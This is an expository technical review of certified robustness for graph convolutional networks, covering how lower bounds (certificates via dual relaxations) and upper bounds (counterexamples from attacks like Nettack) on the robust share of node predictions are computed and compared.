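# Lower and upper bounds on the robustness of graph convolutional networks

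## What is being bounded, and why there are two sides

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input, consisting of a set of nodes, the edges between them, and a list of features for each node. The graph convolutional network (GCN) is among the best-studied kinds. A standard task is to classify the papers in a citation network by topic. Each node is a paper, each edge is a citation, and the features record which words from a vocabulary occur in the paper.

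Small changes to such a graph can alter what the network predicts. In *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation*, Chen, Marussy and colleagues (2024) imagine a GCN that identifies predatory conferences in a publication database, and an author who misleads it by carefully choosing a publication date. A prediction is robust if no change within a stated limit alters it. The share of robust predictions has an exact value, but nobody knows how to compute it except for small networks. Researchers can instead bound it from below by proving that no harmful change exists for some inputs, and from above by finding harmful changes for others.

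### The network

A GCN works in layers, and each layer holds one vector per node. To get from one layer to the next, every node first replaces its vector by a weighted average of its own vector and those of its neighbours. A weight matrix and a bias vector, which training fixes and all nodes share, then transform the result. Finally the ReLU function sets every negative entry to zero and leaves the rest alone. In symbols,

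$$H^{(l+1)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat A\, H^{(l)} W^{(l)} + b^{(l)}\right), \qquad H^{(0)} = X,$$

where $X$ is the feature matrix, with one row per node, and $\hat A$ holds the averaging weights. Every node also has a self-loop, an edge to itself, so that its own vector enters the average. The weight between nodes $n$ and $m$ is $1/\sqrt{d_n d_m}$, where $d$ counts a node's edges including the self-loop. (The weights at a node need not add up to exactly 1, so "average" is a little loose.) The last layer yields one score per class for each node, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

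Each averaging step carries information across one edge, so a network with two such steps bases its prediction for a node only on that node's two-hop neighbourhood. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, simplify the problem by keeping only this neighbourhood when they study a target node. The dependence on neighbours also makes graphs harder to defend, because an attacker can change the prediction for a node by editing its neighbours and not the node itself.

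Some classifiers label whole graphs instead of single nodes. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) defines a version in which the network adds up the final vectors of all nodes and passes the sum through one more linear layer to get the graph's class scores. Robustness then means that the graph's label stays the same, and the share being bounded is a share of graphs rather than nodes.

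### What an attacker may change

With binary features, the natural change is a flip from 0 to 1 or back. Work on image classifiers usually lets every input value move by some small amount, often less than 0.1, but as Zügner and Günnemann point out, a limit below 1 would permit no change at all to a binary feature. They count flips instead. A global budget $Q$ caps the number of flips over all the nodes in reach of the target, and a local budget $q$ caps the number at any one node:

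$$\|X' - X\|_0 \le Q, \qquad \|X'_n - X_n\|_0 \le q \ \text{ for every node } n.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the nonzero entries. In the experiments on Cora-ML, a citation graph of 2,995 papers with 2,879 binary features each, the local budget was 1% of the features, rounded down to 28 flips per paper, and the global budget varied.

Edge changes also require a set of fragile edges, which are the node pairs whose edge the attacker is assumed able to add or delete. Lu and colleagues allow at most $\Delta$ changes within this set overall and at most $\delta$ at any node. The attacker can only delete edges if the fragile set consists of the existing edges, but can also insert them if the set contains all pairs of distinct nodes. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) combines feature changes and edge changes in a single space of allowed graphs,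 with a separate budget for each. In all these settings, the network's weights stay fixed after training, and the attacker changes only its input.

### The margin, the robust share and the largest safe budget

Let $\mathcal P$ be the set of inputs within the budget, let $f_{i,c}(G')$ be the score of class $c$ for node $i$ on an altered input $G'$, and let $y_i$ be the class that the network predicts on the original. The worst-case margin is the smallest lead that $y_i$ keeps over any rival:

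$$m_i = \min_{G' \in \mathcal P}\ \min_{c \ne y_i}\ \left( f_{i,y_i}(G') - f_{i,c}(G') \right).$$

The prediction is robust when $m_i > 0$. Over $n$ nodes, the robust share is

$$R = \frac{\#\{\, i : m_i > 0 \,\}}{n}.$$

Like this report, Chen and colleagues require a strictly positive margin, so a tie counts as a failure, whereas Lu and colleagues count a tie as robust. More importantly, $R$ does not measure accuracy. A network that assigned every paper to the same topic would have a robust share of 100%.

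The definition also treats each node as a separate target, so the attacker may alter the graph differently for each one. Chen and colleagues contrast this with collective robustness, where the attacker must choose one altered graph for all nodes, and the measure is the share of predictions that stay the same under the worst such choice. A robust node's prediction stays the same under every allowed alteration, so the collective share is never smaller than $R$. Certificates for single nodes therefore carry over to the collective setting, but counterexamples do not, because ten nodes may each require a different alteration, and combining all ten may exceed the attacker's budget.

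Enlarging the budget can only add options for the attacker, so $m_i$ never rises as $Q$ grows. That gives each node a largest safe budget,

$$Q_i^{*} = \max\{\, Q : m_i(Q) > 0 \,\},$$

which Lu and colleagues, working with edges, call the robustness radius. The two quantities are readings of the same curve: $R$ at budget $Q$ is the share of nodes with $Q_i^{*} \ge Q$, and the average of $Q_i^{*}$ is the sum of $R$ over all budgets from 1 upwards. A certifier finds a safe value for $Q_i^{*}$ by raising the budget one step at a time until its proof fails. For ordinarily trained GCNs, Zügner and Günnemann report that the largest budget they could certify was 16.36 flips on Cora-ML and 6.77 on Citeseer, another citation graph, averaged over nodes. The true averages may be higher.

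### A two-node example

A network small enough to check by hand makes these definitions concrete. An edge joins two nodes, $u$ and $v$, and both have self-loops, so each has degree 2 and every averaging weight is 1/2. Each node has two binary features, and all four entries are 0. There are two hidden units. The first feature feeds them with weights 4 and 2, the second with weights 2 and 4, and both have bias −1:

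$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = (-1, -1).$$

The target is $u$. Since $u$ and $v$ average the same two vectors with the same weights, their hidden values $h_1$ and $h_2$ agree, and a second averaging step does not change them. The predicted class has a constant score $c$ and the only other class has score $h_1 + h_2$, so the margin is $c - h_1 - h_2$. The budget allows one flip.

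| Flipped entry | Inputs to the hidden units | $h_1$, $h_2$ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | $c$ |
| first feature of $u$ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | $c - 1$ |
| first feature of $v$ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | $c - 1$ |
| second feature of $u$ | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | $c - 1$ |
| second feature of $v$ | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | $c - 1$ |

The averaging halves the weights, so any flip adds 2 to the input of one hidden unit and 1 to the input of the other. The worst-case margin is therefore $c - 1$. The prediction is robust at $c = 1.6$ and $c = 1.2$, where this margin is 0.6 and 0.2 respectively. At $c = 0.9$ the margin is −0.1, and any one of the four flips changes the predicted class.

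### From a bound on the margin to a bound on the share

Enumeration works here because there are only four flips to try. Computing the exact minimum is infeasible for a real network, but a lower or upper bound on it can still settle whether the prediction can be changed. Suppose a method computes a lower bound $\underline m_i \le m_i$. If $\underline m_i$ is positive, so is $m_i$, and the bound is a certificate, meaning a proof that no change within the budget alters this prediction. Methods usually get such a bound from a relaxation, an easier problem that allows everything the network can do and some things it cannot.

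The other side is simpler. Take any allowed change, run the network on it, and call the resulting margin $\overline m_i$. A minimum cannot exceed the value at any single point, so $m_i \le \overline m_i$. If $\overline m_i$ is negative, the change is a counterexample. Counting nodes on both sides gives

$$\frac{\#\{\, i : \underline m_i > 0 \,\}}{n} \ \le\ R\ \le\ \frac{\#\{\, i : \overline m_i > 0 \,\}}{n}.$$

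Under the strict convention, an exact tie, $\overline m_i = 0$, also makes the node non-robust. The left-hand side is the share of nodes with a certificate, which is what the unqualified term "lower bound" refers to. The right-hand side, the "upper bound", is the share of nodes without a known counterexample. If a method certifies 60 nodes out of 100 and finds counterexamples for 25, the robust share lies between 60% and 75%. The remaining 15 nodes are undecided, and their share is the gap between the bounds.

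Only the signs of the lower and upper bounds on a node's margin affect the count. A node whose margin is known to lie between 0.1 and 5 is settled, even though the estimate is crude, while one whose margin is only known to lie between −0.01 and 0.01 is not. Tightening the bounds on a margin narrows the gap in the count only if one of them changes sign.

The word "bound" has a second use in this literature. Most certifiers begin by computing activation bounds, the smallest and largest values that a hidden unit could take within the budget. In the two-node example, the input to each hidden unit lies between −1 and 1. Activation bounds don't measure robustness directly, and an upper activation bound does not lead to an upper bound on the robust share. Zügner and Günnemann use both the lower and upper activation bounds in their certificates, so both contribute to the lower bound on the share.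 The tighter they are, the more nodes the method can certify.

### Why nobody simply computes the minimum

Zügner and Günnemann name two obstacles: features are discrete, so gradient descent cannot search the attacker's options directly, and ReLU makes the margin a nonconvex function of the input. Without ReLU the problem would be easy, because each flip would shift the margin by a fixed amount and the worst change would consist of the most damaging flips that fit the two budgets. With ReLU, the damage from one flip depends on the others. In the two-node example, one flip lowers the margin by 1, but any two flips lower it by 4, because most of the first flip's effect goes into lifting the hidden units out of the region where ReLU returns zero.

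Checking every possible perturbation is infeasible even for a small neighbourhood. If a target node in Cora-ML has ten nodes in its neighbourhood, those nodes have 28,790 feature entries between them. A budget of one flip requires only 28,790 runs of the network, but a budget of two requires about 414 million. Zügner and Günnemann compare their training methods at a budget of twelve. There are about $7 \times 10^{44}$ ways to flip exactly twelve entries, all of them within the local budget of 28 flips per node. A computer that tried a billion per second would need about $10^{28}$ years.

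Having many candidates does not by itself make a problem hard, because an algorithm may be able to skip nearly all of them. For edge changes, however, Lu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a harmful change exists is NP-complete. This means that the problem belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and that it is as hard as any question in that class. Nobody knows a fast algorithm that solves every instance of an NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

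The proof encodes the subset-sum problem as a graph. This problem asks whether some of the integers in a list of positive integers add up to exactly a target $t$. Lu and colleagues give a node $v$ one neighbour for each integer, with that integer as its feature, and one further neighbour with the feature $-t$. The attacker may delete up to all but one of the edges. The network adds up the features of the remaining neighbours and takes the absolute value of the sum, which it can do with two ReLU units because $|a| = \mathrm{ReLU}(a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a)$. That value is the score of class 2, and the score of class 1 is always 1/2.

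Take the integers 3, 5 and 8 and the target $t = 11$. With all edges in place, the sum is 3 + 5 + 8 − 11 = 5, and class 2 wins. If the attacker deletes the edge from the 5, the sum is 0 and class 1 wins. The sum is always an integer, so class 1 can win only when it is exactly zero. Since at least one edge has to remain, that happens only when the remaining integers add up to $t$. Setting aside the trivial case in which the whole list already adds up to $t$, an attacker who could always tell whether a harmful deletion exists could solve every subset-sum problem.

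The result is strong because the network in this construction never changes. It has two layers and a few weights, and the difficulty comes entirely from the graph. The same holds for a variant that takes the mean of the neighbours instead of the sum. For networks that take the maximum, the proof needs a network that grows with the puzzle. The degree-weighted average of a GCN is strictly neither a sum nor a mean, but there is little reason to expect it to be easier. For feature changes, Chen and colleagues note that computing exact robustness is already a serious computational problem for the simplest ordinary neural networks.

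This kind of hardness describes the worst case over all inputs, and it depends on the model. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) studies models whose predictions depend on the graph through PageRank, a measure of how often a random walk visits each node. Certificates for these models can be computed efficiently, and they are exact under many assumptions about the attacker. A GCN with ReLU between its averaging steps lacks the structure that makes this possible.

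### Why the two sides are unequal

Anyone can check a counterexample, no matter how the attacker found it. The attacker lists the changed entries, and the checker confirms that they are within the budget and runs the network once to see whether the prediction changes.

A prediction is robust only if no allowed change alters it, and each run of the network tests only one change. Three harmless flips in the two-node example do not prove robustness until someone tries the fourth or proves that it is harmless too. Lu and colleagues call the robustness problem NP-complete in their main text, but their appendix contains a proof of the exact statement, that robustness is coNP-complete. This means that when a harmful change exists, there is a short proof that it does. If every robust prediction also had a short, quickly checkable proof, the classes NP and coNP would be equal, which few complexity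 theorists believe.

Many individual predictions have short proofs of robustness, such as a positive $\underline m_i$ from a relaxation, and methods from the past several years produce these proofs for thousands of nodes. But a fast method that returned either a certificate or a counterexample for every input would solve an NP-complete problem. Unless P = NP, every fast method therefore leaves some inputs undecided, though how many is still an open question.

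### Sound, complete and exact

Chen and colleagues describe the two sides as two kinds of certifier, each of which flags nodes as robust. A certifier is sound if every node it flags is robust, and complete if it flags every robust node. The share of nodes that a sound certifier flags is a lower bound on $R$, and the share that a complete certifier flags is an upper bound.

Completeness in this sense is a weak property, since a complete certifier may flag too many nodes. A certifier that flags every node without examining the network is complete, but its upper bound of 100% is useless. Likewise, a certifier that flags no nodes is trivially sound. A search for counterexamples becomes a complete certifier if it flags each node for which it finds no counterexample, though one may still exist.

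Elsewhere in the verification literature, "complete" often has a much stronger meaning: that a method decides every case correctly. Lu and colleagues use the word in this sense when they call their fast solvers incomplete because the solvers may return "unknown". Chen and colleagues would call a method that meets the stronger standard both sound and complete, and its two bounds coincide. "Exact" is a less ambiguous name. Exact verifiers for graph networks exist, but they have to search, and the worst-case running time of the one Lu and colleagues built doubles with each additional fragile edge.

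## 2018 to 2019: attacks, and the first certificate that gave both verdicts

Research on the robustness of graph networks began with attacks. In 2018, two groups working in parallel showed that small edits to a graph could change a GCN's predictions. A successful attack is a counterexample to robustness, so this work could lower the upper bound on the robust share but could not raise the lower bound. The first method to supply both bounds came in 2019.

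### The attacks of 2018

Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, introduced Nettack, which changes both edges and features. It searches on a simplified copy of the network with ReLU removed. The two layers then collapse into one, and the class scores become

$$\hat A^2 X W$$

with a single trained weight matrix $W$. The exact effect of any one change on this copy is cheap to compute. Nettack scores every permitted edge and feature change, applies the one that most helps the strongest rival class, and repeats until it has used up the budget. It skips changes that an observer might notice, such as those that distort the distribution of degrees in the graph or give a paper a word that seldom occurs alongside its other words.

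The simplified copy only guides the search, so the attack has to be tested on a real network. Zügner and colleagues made this test harder for the attacker by retraining the GCN on the altered graph. When the attacker could make two more changes than the target had neighbours, the share of targets in Cora-ML that the GCN classified correctly fell from 90% to 1%. A cruder attack, which linked the target to random nodes of other classes, left 61% correct. Each trial used 40 targets that the simplified copy had classified correctly, half of them with especially large or small margins, so these percentages don't describe the whole graph. Because the GCN was retrained, they also aren't bounds on the robust share of one fixed network, although Nettack succeeded against fixed weights too.

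Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, compared several ways to search for damaging changes to a graph's edges, the only part they altered. Their gradient attack treats each edge as a continuous variable and changes the edges with the largest gradients. Their genetic algorithm keeps a population of 100 altered graphs and recombines the most damaging ones. They also used reinforcement learning to train an agent that picks edges one after another. In one experiment on Cora, a citation graph of 2,708 papers, the attacker could delete only one edge within two hops of the target, which left few enough options that Dai and colleagues could also try them all.

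| Attack on Cora (one deleted edge) | Accuracy of the GCN |
|---|---|
| none | 81.0% |
| random deletion | 78.5% |
| gradient | 71.3% |
| genetic algorithm | 71.2% |
| trained agent | 71.2% |
| every possible deletion | 70.7% |

The last row is exact because the search tried every possible single deletion. It gives accuracy rather than the robust share, so papers that the network gets wrong from the start also count as failures. Random deletion found only about a quarter of the papers that one deletion could flip. The cleverer attacks came within a percentage point of the true value, but confirming that required the exhaustive search, which is impractical beyond the first few changes.

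In a starker example, Dai and colleagues trained a whole-graph classifier to count the connected components of a graph. On graphs of 15 to 20 nodes, one version was 98.9% accurate. The genetic algorithm reduced its accuracy to 65.3%, but the gradient attack reduced it only to 95.8%, doing slightly less damage than random changes. Someone who had tried only the gradient attack might therefore have called the classifier robust. Dai and colleagues suspect that the network's final step, which pools all the node vectors into one, passes nearly the same gradient back to every edge, so the gradient doesn't distinguish useful changes from useless ones.

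A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that an input is robust, because the search may have missed a harmful change. Research on image classifiers had already met this problem. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, recall a defence called distillation that "was effective at preventing adversarial examples until it was not". Attacks remain useful for finding upper bounds, and *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) still includes Nettack among the attacks it compares. A lower bound needs an argument that covers every allowed change at once.

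### Bounding each hidden unit

Wong and Kolter built such an argument for ordinary networks with continuous inputs. They enclose the set of possible final-layer outputs under the allowed changes in a larger convex set, which is easier to search. If the predicted class wins everywhere in the larger set, no allowed change can alter the prediction. In 2019, Zügner and Günnemann extended the method to GCNs to handle an attacker who can alter several nodes at once but can only flip binary features. They left edge changes, which also alter the averaging weights, to later work.

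Their calculation first cuts the network down to the target's two-hop neighbourhood, where only the target and its direct neighbours need hidden values. The GCNs in their experiments have 32 hidden units per node, so a target with ten direct neighbours requires 352 ReLUs, whatever the size of the rest of the graph.

Next come the activation bounds. Let $z_{nj}$ be the input to hidden unit $j$ at node $n$:

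$$z_{nj} = \sum_m \hat A_{nm} \sum_d X_{md}\, W^{(0)}_{dj} + b^{(0)}_j.$$

No ReLU is applied before $z_{nj}$ is computed, so the effects of separate flips add up. Turning feature $d$ of node $m$ from 0 to 1 changes $z_{nj}$ by $\hat A_{nm} W^{(0)}_{dj}$, and turning it from 1 to 0 changes $z_{nj}$ by the same amount with the opposite sign. To find the largest possible value $\overline z_{nj}$, the method lists the increases that flips at each node could cause, keeps the $q$ largest per node, pools them, and adds the $Q$ largest in the pool to the original value. The smallest possible value $\underline z_{nj}$ comes from the largest decreases in the same way.

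These bounds are tight for a single hidden unit, because some allowed set of flips reaches each of them. Together they are too loose, because they let two units reach their maxima at once even though the flips that maximize one may barely raise the other. In the two-node example of the previous section, one flip can raise either hidden unit's input from −1 to 1, but no single flip does this to both.

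The bounds become looser still in networks with more than one hidden layer. From the second hidden layer on, the inputs are no longer binary, so Zügner and Günnemann use a cruder rule. They assume that every unit in the layer below takes whichever extreme is worse for the unit under study, even if no single set of flips could produce all those extremes together. They avoid this problem in their experiments by using a single hidden layer.

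### The triangle

The activation bounds settle many ReLUs outright. If $\underline z_{nj} \ge 0$, the unit passes its input through unchanged for every allowed change, and if $\overline z_{nj} \le 0$ it always returns zero. Both cases are linear. Only the units whose range straddles zero are undetermined, and for these the method replaces the equation $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ by three inequalities (dropping the subscripts):

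$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{\overline z\,(z - \underline z)}{\overline z - \underline z}.$$

On a plot of $h$ against $z$, the constraints form a triangle with corners at $(\underline z, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(\overline z, \overline z)$. The true ReLU follows the two lower edges. The relaxed problem lets $h$ lie anywhere in the triangle, including at values that the real unit never produces for the same $z$.

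The excess is greatest at $z = 0$, where the real unit returns zero and the triangle allows values up to $-\underline z\,\overline z / (\overline z - \underline z)$. A range from −1 to 1 gives an excess of 0.5, while a range from −0.1 to 3 gives less than 0.1 because the unit is on for almost all of that range. The activation bounds therefore matter a great deal, since tighter ranges fix more units as always on or always off and shrink the triangles of the rest.

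The flips are still all-or-nothing, which makes the minimisation hard. Zügner and Günnemann therefore let each feature take any value between 0 and 1, and count the total amount of change against the two budgets. An attacker may then use half a flip on one word and half on another. This turns the problem into a linear program, the minimisation of a linear function under linear constraints, which can be solved efficiently.

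Zügner and Günnemann prove that allowing fractional flips does not loosen the bound further. The relaxed problem always has an optimal solution made of whole flips, so all the looseness comes from relaxing the hidden units.

### The dual, where any feasible point will do

Solving a linear program for every node and every rival class is slow with standard software. An unfinished solution can't serve as a certificate, because a relaxed margin that the algorithm has reduced to 0.3 might still fall to −0.1.

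Every linear program that minimises has a dual that maximises. Any point that satisfies the dual's constraints gives a lower bound on the minimum of the original. If that bound is positive, the relaxed margin is positive, and so is the true one. A poorly chosen point may fail to give a certificate where a better one would have, but it can never give a false certificate.

For a network with one hidden layer, the dual has a concrete reading. Take the lead of the predicted class $y_i$ over one rival $k$. The hidden value $h_{nj}$ enters this lead with the coefficient

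$$a_{nj} = \hat A_{in}\left(W^{(1)}_{j,y_i} - W^{(1)}_{j,k}\right).$$

If $a_{nj}$ is negative, the attacker wants $h_{nj}$ to be large, and its upper bound is the top edge of the triangle, which is a straight line. If $a_{nj}$ is positive, the attacker wants $h_{nj}$ to be small. The lower boundary of the triangle has a kink at zero, but every line $\Omega_{nj} z_{nj}$ with a slope $\Omega_{nj}$ between 0 and 1 stays on or below it. Replacing each undetermined unit with the line for its sign of $a_{nj}$ gives a linear function of the features that never exceeds the real lead for any allowed change.

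Each flip now lowers this linear function by a fixed amount. Let $\Delta_{md}$ be the amount for feature $d$ of node $m$, with $\Delta_{md} = 0$ if the flip would raise the function instead. If $g(\Omega)$ is the value at the original features and $F$ ranges over the sets of flips within the budgets, then

$$\underline m_{ik}(\Omega) = g(\Omega) - \max_{F} \sum_{(m,d) \in F} \Delta_{md}.$$

This is a valid lower bound on the lead over $k$ for any slopes between 0 and 1. The method certifies a node when the bound is positive for every rival class. Deeper networks work the same way, except that the coefficients pass backwards through several layers, much as gradients do in training.

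In the dual as Zügner and Günnemann write it, the maximum over $F$ appears as a set of prices. A variable $\rho$ is the price of one flip from the global budget, and $\eta_m$ is a surcharge for a flip at node $m$. Together they replace the maximum by

$$\sum_{m,d} \max(\Delta_{md} - \eta_m - \rho,\ 0) + q \sum_m \eta_m + Q\rho.$$

The method computes the best dual variables, $\rho$ and $\eta_m$, without a search. It keeps the $q$ largest values of $\Delta$ at each node and pools them. The best $\rho$ is the $Q$-th largest value in the pool, and the best $\eta_m$ is the amount by which the smallest value kept at node $m$ exceeds $\rho$, or zero if it doesn't.

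Suppose that flips at one node would lower the lead by 5, 4 or 3, flips at another would lower it by 2 or 1, and the budgets are $q = 2$ and $Q = 3$. The pool contains 5, 4, 2 and 1, so $\rho = 2$. The surcharge is 4 − 2 = 2 at the first node and zero at the second. The formula gives 1 + 4 + 6 = 11, which equals 5 + 4 + 2, the damage from the three flips an attacker would choose. Fractional flips bring no advantage because, once the slopes are fixed, an attacker can do no better than to take the largest flips whole.

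The slopes $\Omega$ are all that remains to choose. One can improve them step by step with gradient ascent and stop at any time. Zügner and Günnemann mostly don't bother, and adopt a default value from Wong and Kolter:

$$\Omega_{nj} = \frac{\overline z_{nj}}{\overline z_{nj} - \underline z_{nj}}.$$

This is the slope of the triangle's upper edge. The ideal slope is 1 if the worst change leaves the unit on and 0 if it leaves the unit off. The default is in between and equals the fraction of the range that is positive, so a unit with a range from −1 to 3 gets a slope of 0.75. With the default, computing the bound for a node takes about as much computation as running the cut-down network once per class.

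### Reading a counterexample off the dual

The sorting step also lists the features whose flips do the most damage to the linear function. Zügner and Günnemann flip these features, except any with $\Delta_{md} = 0$, and run the altered input through the real network, with its real ReLUs. The list respects both budgets by construction. If the predicted class no longer has the highest score, the change is a counterexample and counts towards the upper bound.

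This second verdict takes little extra computation, because the first calculation has already chosen the flips and only one run per rival class remains. The dual keeps some information about how each hidden unit behaves within the budget, whereas Nettack removes ReLU from the network.

In the two-node example, each flip raises one hidden unit's input from −1 to 1 and the other's from −1 to 0. Both units are therefore undetermined, and the upper edge of their triangle is $h \le (z+1)/2$. The margin is $c - h_1 - h_2$, which the attacker lowers by making both hidden values large, so only the upper edges matter and there are no slopes to choose.

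After any flip, the real hidden values are 1 and 0, and the true margin is $c - 1$. The triangle allows 1 and 0.5, so the relaxed margin is $c - 1.5$. The difference of 0.5 comes entirely from the unit with input 0, which outputs 0 in the real network. The dual gives the same relaxed margin, because each flip raises the sum of the inputs by 3 and the edges have slope 1/2, so $\Delta = 1.5$ for all four entries. Half a flip of each feature would bring both inputs to 0.5 and both relaxed hidden values to 0.75, which also add up to 1.5.

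| $c$ | Relaxed margin | Real margin after the named flip | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | certificate |
| 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.2 | undecided |
| 0.9 | −0.6 | −0.1 | counterexample |

At $c = 1.2$ the prediction is robust, as the enumeration in the previous section showed, but the relaxation is too loose to prove it.

An undecided prediction can also be non-robust. Suppose each node has a third binary feature, also 0, with weights 4.8 and 0. Flipping it adds 2.4 to the input of the first unit and nothing to the second. The first unit now ranges from −1 to 1.4, and its upper edge has a slope of 7/12. In the dual, flipping the first feature lowers the margin by about 1.67 and flipping the third lowers it by only 1.4, so the method selects the first. In the real network, flipping the first feature lowers the margin by 1 and flipping the third lowers it by 1.4. At $c = 1.2$, flipping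 the third feature changes the prediction, but the method tests the first, gets a positive margin of 0.2, and leaves the node undecided. The relaxation overestimates the effect of some flips more than others, so it can rank them incorrectly.

### What the 2019 experiments found

Zügner and Günnemann tested the method on three citation graphs, with 10% of the nodes labelled for training. The local budget of 1% of the features allowed 37 flips per node on Citeseer, 28 on Cora-ML and 5 on PubMed.

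| | Citeseer | Cora-ML | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers (nodes) | 3,312 | 2,995 | 19,717 |
| Citations (edges) | 4,715 | 8,416 | 44,324 |
| Features per paper | 3,703 | 2,879 | 500 |
| Topics (classes) | 6 | 7 | 3 |

On ordinarily trained networks, the method left at most 30% of the nodes undecided on all three graphs, whatever the global budget. At a global budget of 12 flips, it certified about 54% of the nodes in Cora-ML and found counterexamples for about a quarter, so between roughly 54% and 75% of the nodes were robust. On Citeseer it certified about 17% and found counterexamples for about two thirds, so between 17% and roughly a third were robust. On PubMed it certified 15%. Twelve flips are very few for a neighbourhood with tens of thousands of feature entries, so the counterexamples show that the Citeseer network in particular was fragile, however loose the certificates are.

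The true gap may have been smaller than these figures suggest. Chen and colleagues later found and fixed a fault in the 2019 code that had made the upper bounds looser than necessary. Zügner and Günnemann also saw no need for a comparison with attacks such as Nettack, because their method gives provable guarantees. That reasoning holds only for the lower bound, because the upper bound depends on how well the method searches. A dedicated attack might have found counterexamples for some of the undecided nodes.

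They checked how much the relaxation and the default slopes loosened the bound. For each node they compared the dual value with the margin that the named flips produced. With optimised slopes the two were equal for most nodes, which means the method had found the true minimum exactly, since it lies between them. With the default slopes the difference was larger, though still small for most nodes.

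The default also lowered the largest certifiable budget, averaged over nodes, by 0.54 flips on Cora-ML, 0.18 on Citeseer and 2.3 on PubMed. Zügner and Günnemann call the difference negligible and use the default in all their later experiments. This seems fair for Cora-ML and Citeseer, where the loss was only about 3% of the average. But the PubMed average was only 5.82 with the default, so optimisation would have raised it by about 40%. Anyone who wants the best lower bound on a graph like PubMed has good reason to use the extra computing time.

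Nearly all the Cora-ML nodes certified for budgets of 50 or more had neighbourhoods in which the network assigned at least 80% of the nodes to the same class as the target. Nodes of medium degree were the easiest to certify. Zügner and Günnemann suggest that this is because each neighbour of a low-degree node has a large influence on it, while a high-degree node gives the attacker more places to make changes. This is plausible, but they measured certified budgets, and a node with many neighbours also has many hidden units that the relaxation may overestimate, so the lower bounds alone can't distinguish fragile nodes from those that are merely hard to certify.

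Training software can differentiate every step of the bound, so Zügner and Günnemann could also train networks to have better certificates. They added a penalty of $\max(0,\ M - \underline m_{ik})$ for each rival class to the usual training loss, which pushes the bound up until it reaches a target $M$. They applied the penalty to unlabelled nodes too, using the network's own prediction in place of the label and a smaller $M$ to avoid making the network overconfident about predictions that might be wrong. Training against a budget of 12 raised the certified share at that budget from 17% to 76% on Citeseer, from 54% to 91% on Cora-ML and from 15% to 63% on PubMed. Accuracy on unlabelled nodes stayed within about a percentage point, though on PubMed accuracy on the labelled nodes fell from 99% to 90%. On Citeseer, the new network is more robust and not just easier to analyse, because counterexamples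 had put an upper bound of about a third on the old network's robust share, and the new network's is at least 76%.

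## 2019 to 2022: bounds when edges change, and for whole-graph classifiers

The 2019 method of Zügner and Günnemann assumes that an attacker can flip words in the papers but cannot change the citations (edges) between them. If the attacker can add or delete edges, the averaging matrix $\hat A$ also changes, and the calculation no longer works. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers found bounds for this setting, but each result restricts either the network or the attacker.

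### Why edges are harder than features

A feature flip shifts the input of a first-layer hidden unit by a fixed amount, but an edge change does not. Deleting an edge at node $i$ lowers the node's degree $d_i$, which raises the weight $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$ of every remaining edge at $i$.

Even when the margin is a plain average, the effects of deleting several edges do not simply add up. Suppose a node's own value is 1, its three neighbours have the values 5, 3 and −7, and the margin is the average of all four, which is 0.5. Deleting the edge to the 5 lowers the average to −1, a drop of 1.5. Deleting only the edge to the 3 lowers it to about −0.33, a drop of 0.83. Deleting both leaves 1 and −7, whose average is −3, so the drop is 3.5, more than the 2.33 total of the separate drops. Feature flips interact like this only through ReLU, but the edge deletions in this example interact without it.

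A second averaging step multiplies $\hat A$ by hidden values that already depend on $\hat A$, so the margin contains products of unknowns. These products make the minimisation nonconvex even after the triangle relaxation replaces ReLU with linear constraints. In an undirected graph, each edge also appears in two rows of the matrix, one for each endpoint, and a change that hurts the prediction through one row may help it through the other.

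### Two certificates for single nodes

Bojchevski and Günnemann avoided the products by choosing a different model. A small neural network first computes class scores for each node from that node's features alone. Edges come in only afterwards, when the model averages these scores over the whole graph. The weights for a target node come from a random walker who follows a random edge with probability $\alpha$ (0.85 in the experiments) and otherwise jumps back to the target. The weight $\pi_u$ of node $u$ is the share of time the walker spends there. If $H_{u,c}$ is the score of class $c$ at node $u$ before averaging, the lead of class $y$ over class $c$ is

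$$\sum_u \pi_u\,(H_{u,y} - H_{u,c}).$$

An attacker who edits edges can't alter $H$. All that remains is to steer the walker towards nodes that favour the rival class.

If there is only a local budget, the method is exact, with no gap between the lower and upper bounds. The algorithm starts from any allowed graph and computes how much the attacker gains when the walker is at each node. It then makes the permitted changes that help the attacker most at every node, and repeats until nothing improves. Bojchevski and Günnemann prove that the final graph is the worst one possible. The same graph is worst for every target node, so one run per pair of classes covers the whole graph. Cora-ML, which has 2,995 papers and seven classes, needs at most 49 runs. Each node gets either a certificate or a counterexample.

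Under a global budget, all nodes share one allowance of edge changes, and the problem becomes NP-hard. Bojchevski and Günnemann relax this case to a linear program, which yields only a lower bound on the margin. If that bound is negative, one can run the model on a graph built from the relaxed solution, but the prediction may not change. Exactness also depends on treating edges as directed. In an undirected graph, the algorithm's attacker could delete a link in one direction and keep it in the other. The certificates would still hold against a real attacker, who has fewer options, but some counterexamples would rely on changes that are not allowed.

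Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks under Structure Perturbations*, kept the ordinary GCN, with ReLU between its averaging steps, and restricted the changes to edge deletions. They assumed an attacker might already have inserted some edges into the observed graph, so the unknown clean graph is a few deletions away. If no allowed set of deletions changes the prediction, the inserted edges can't have changed it either.

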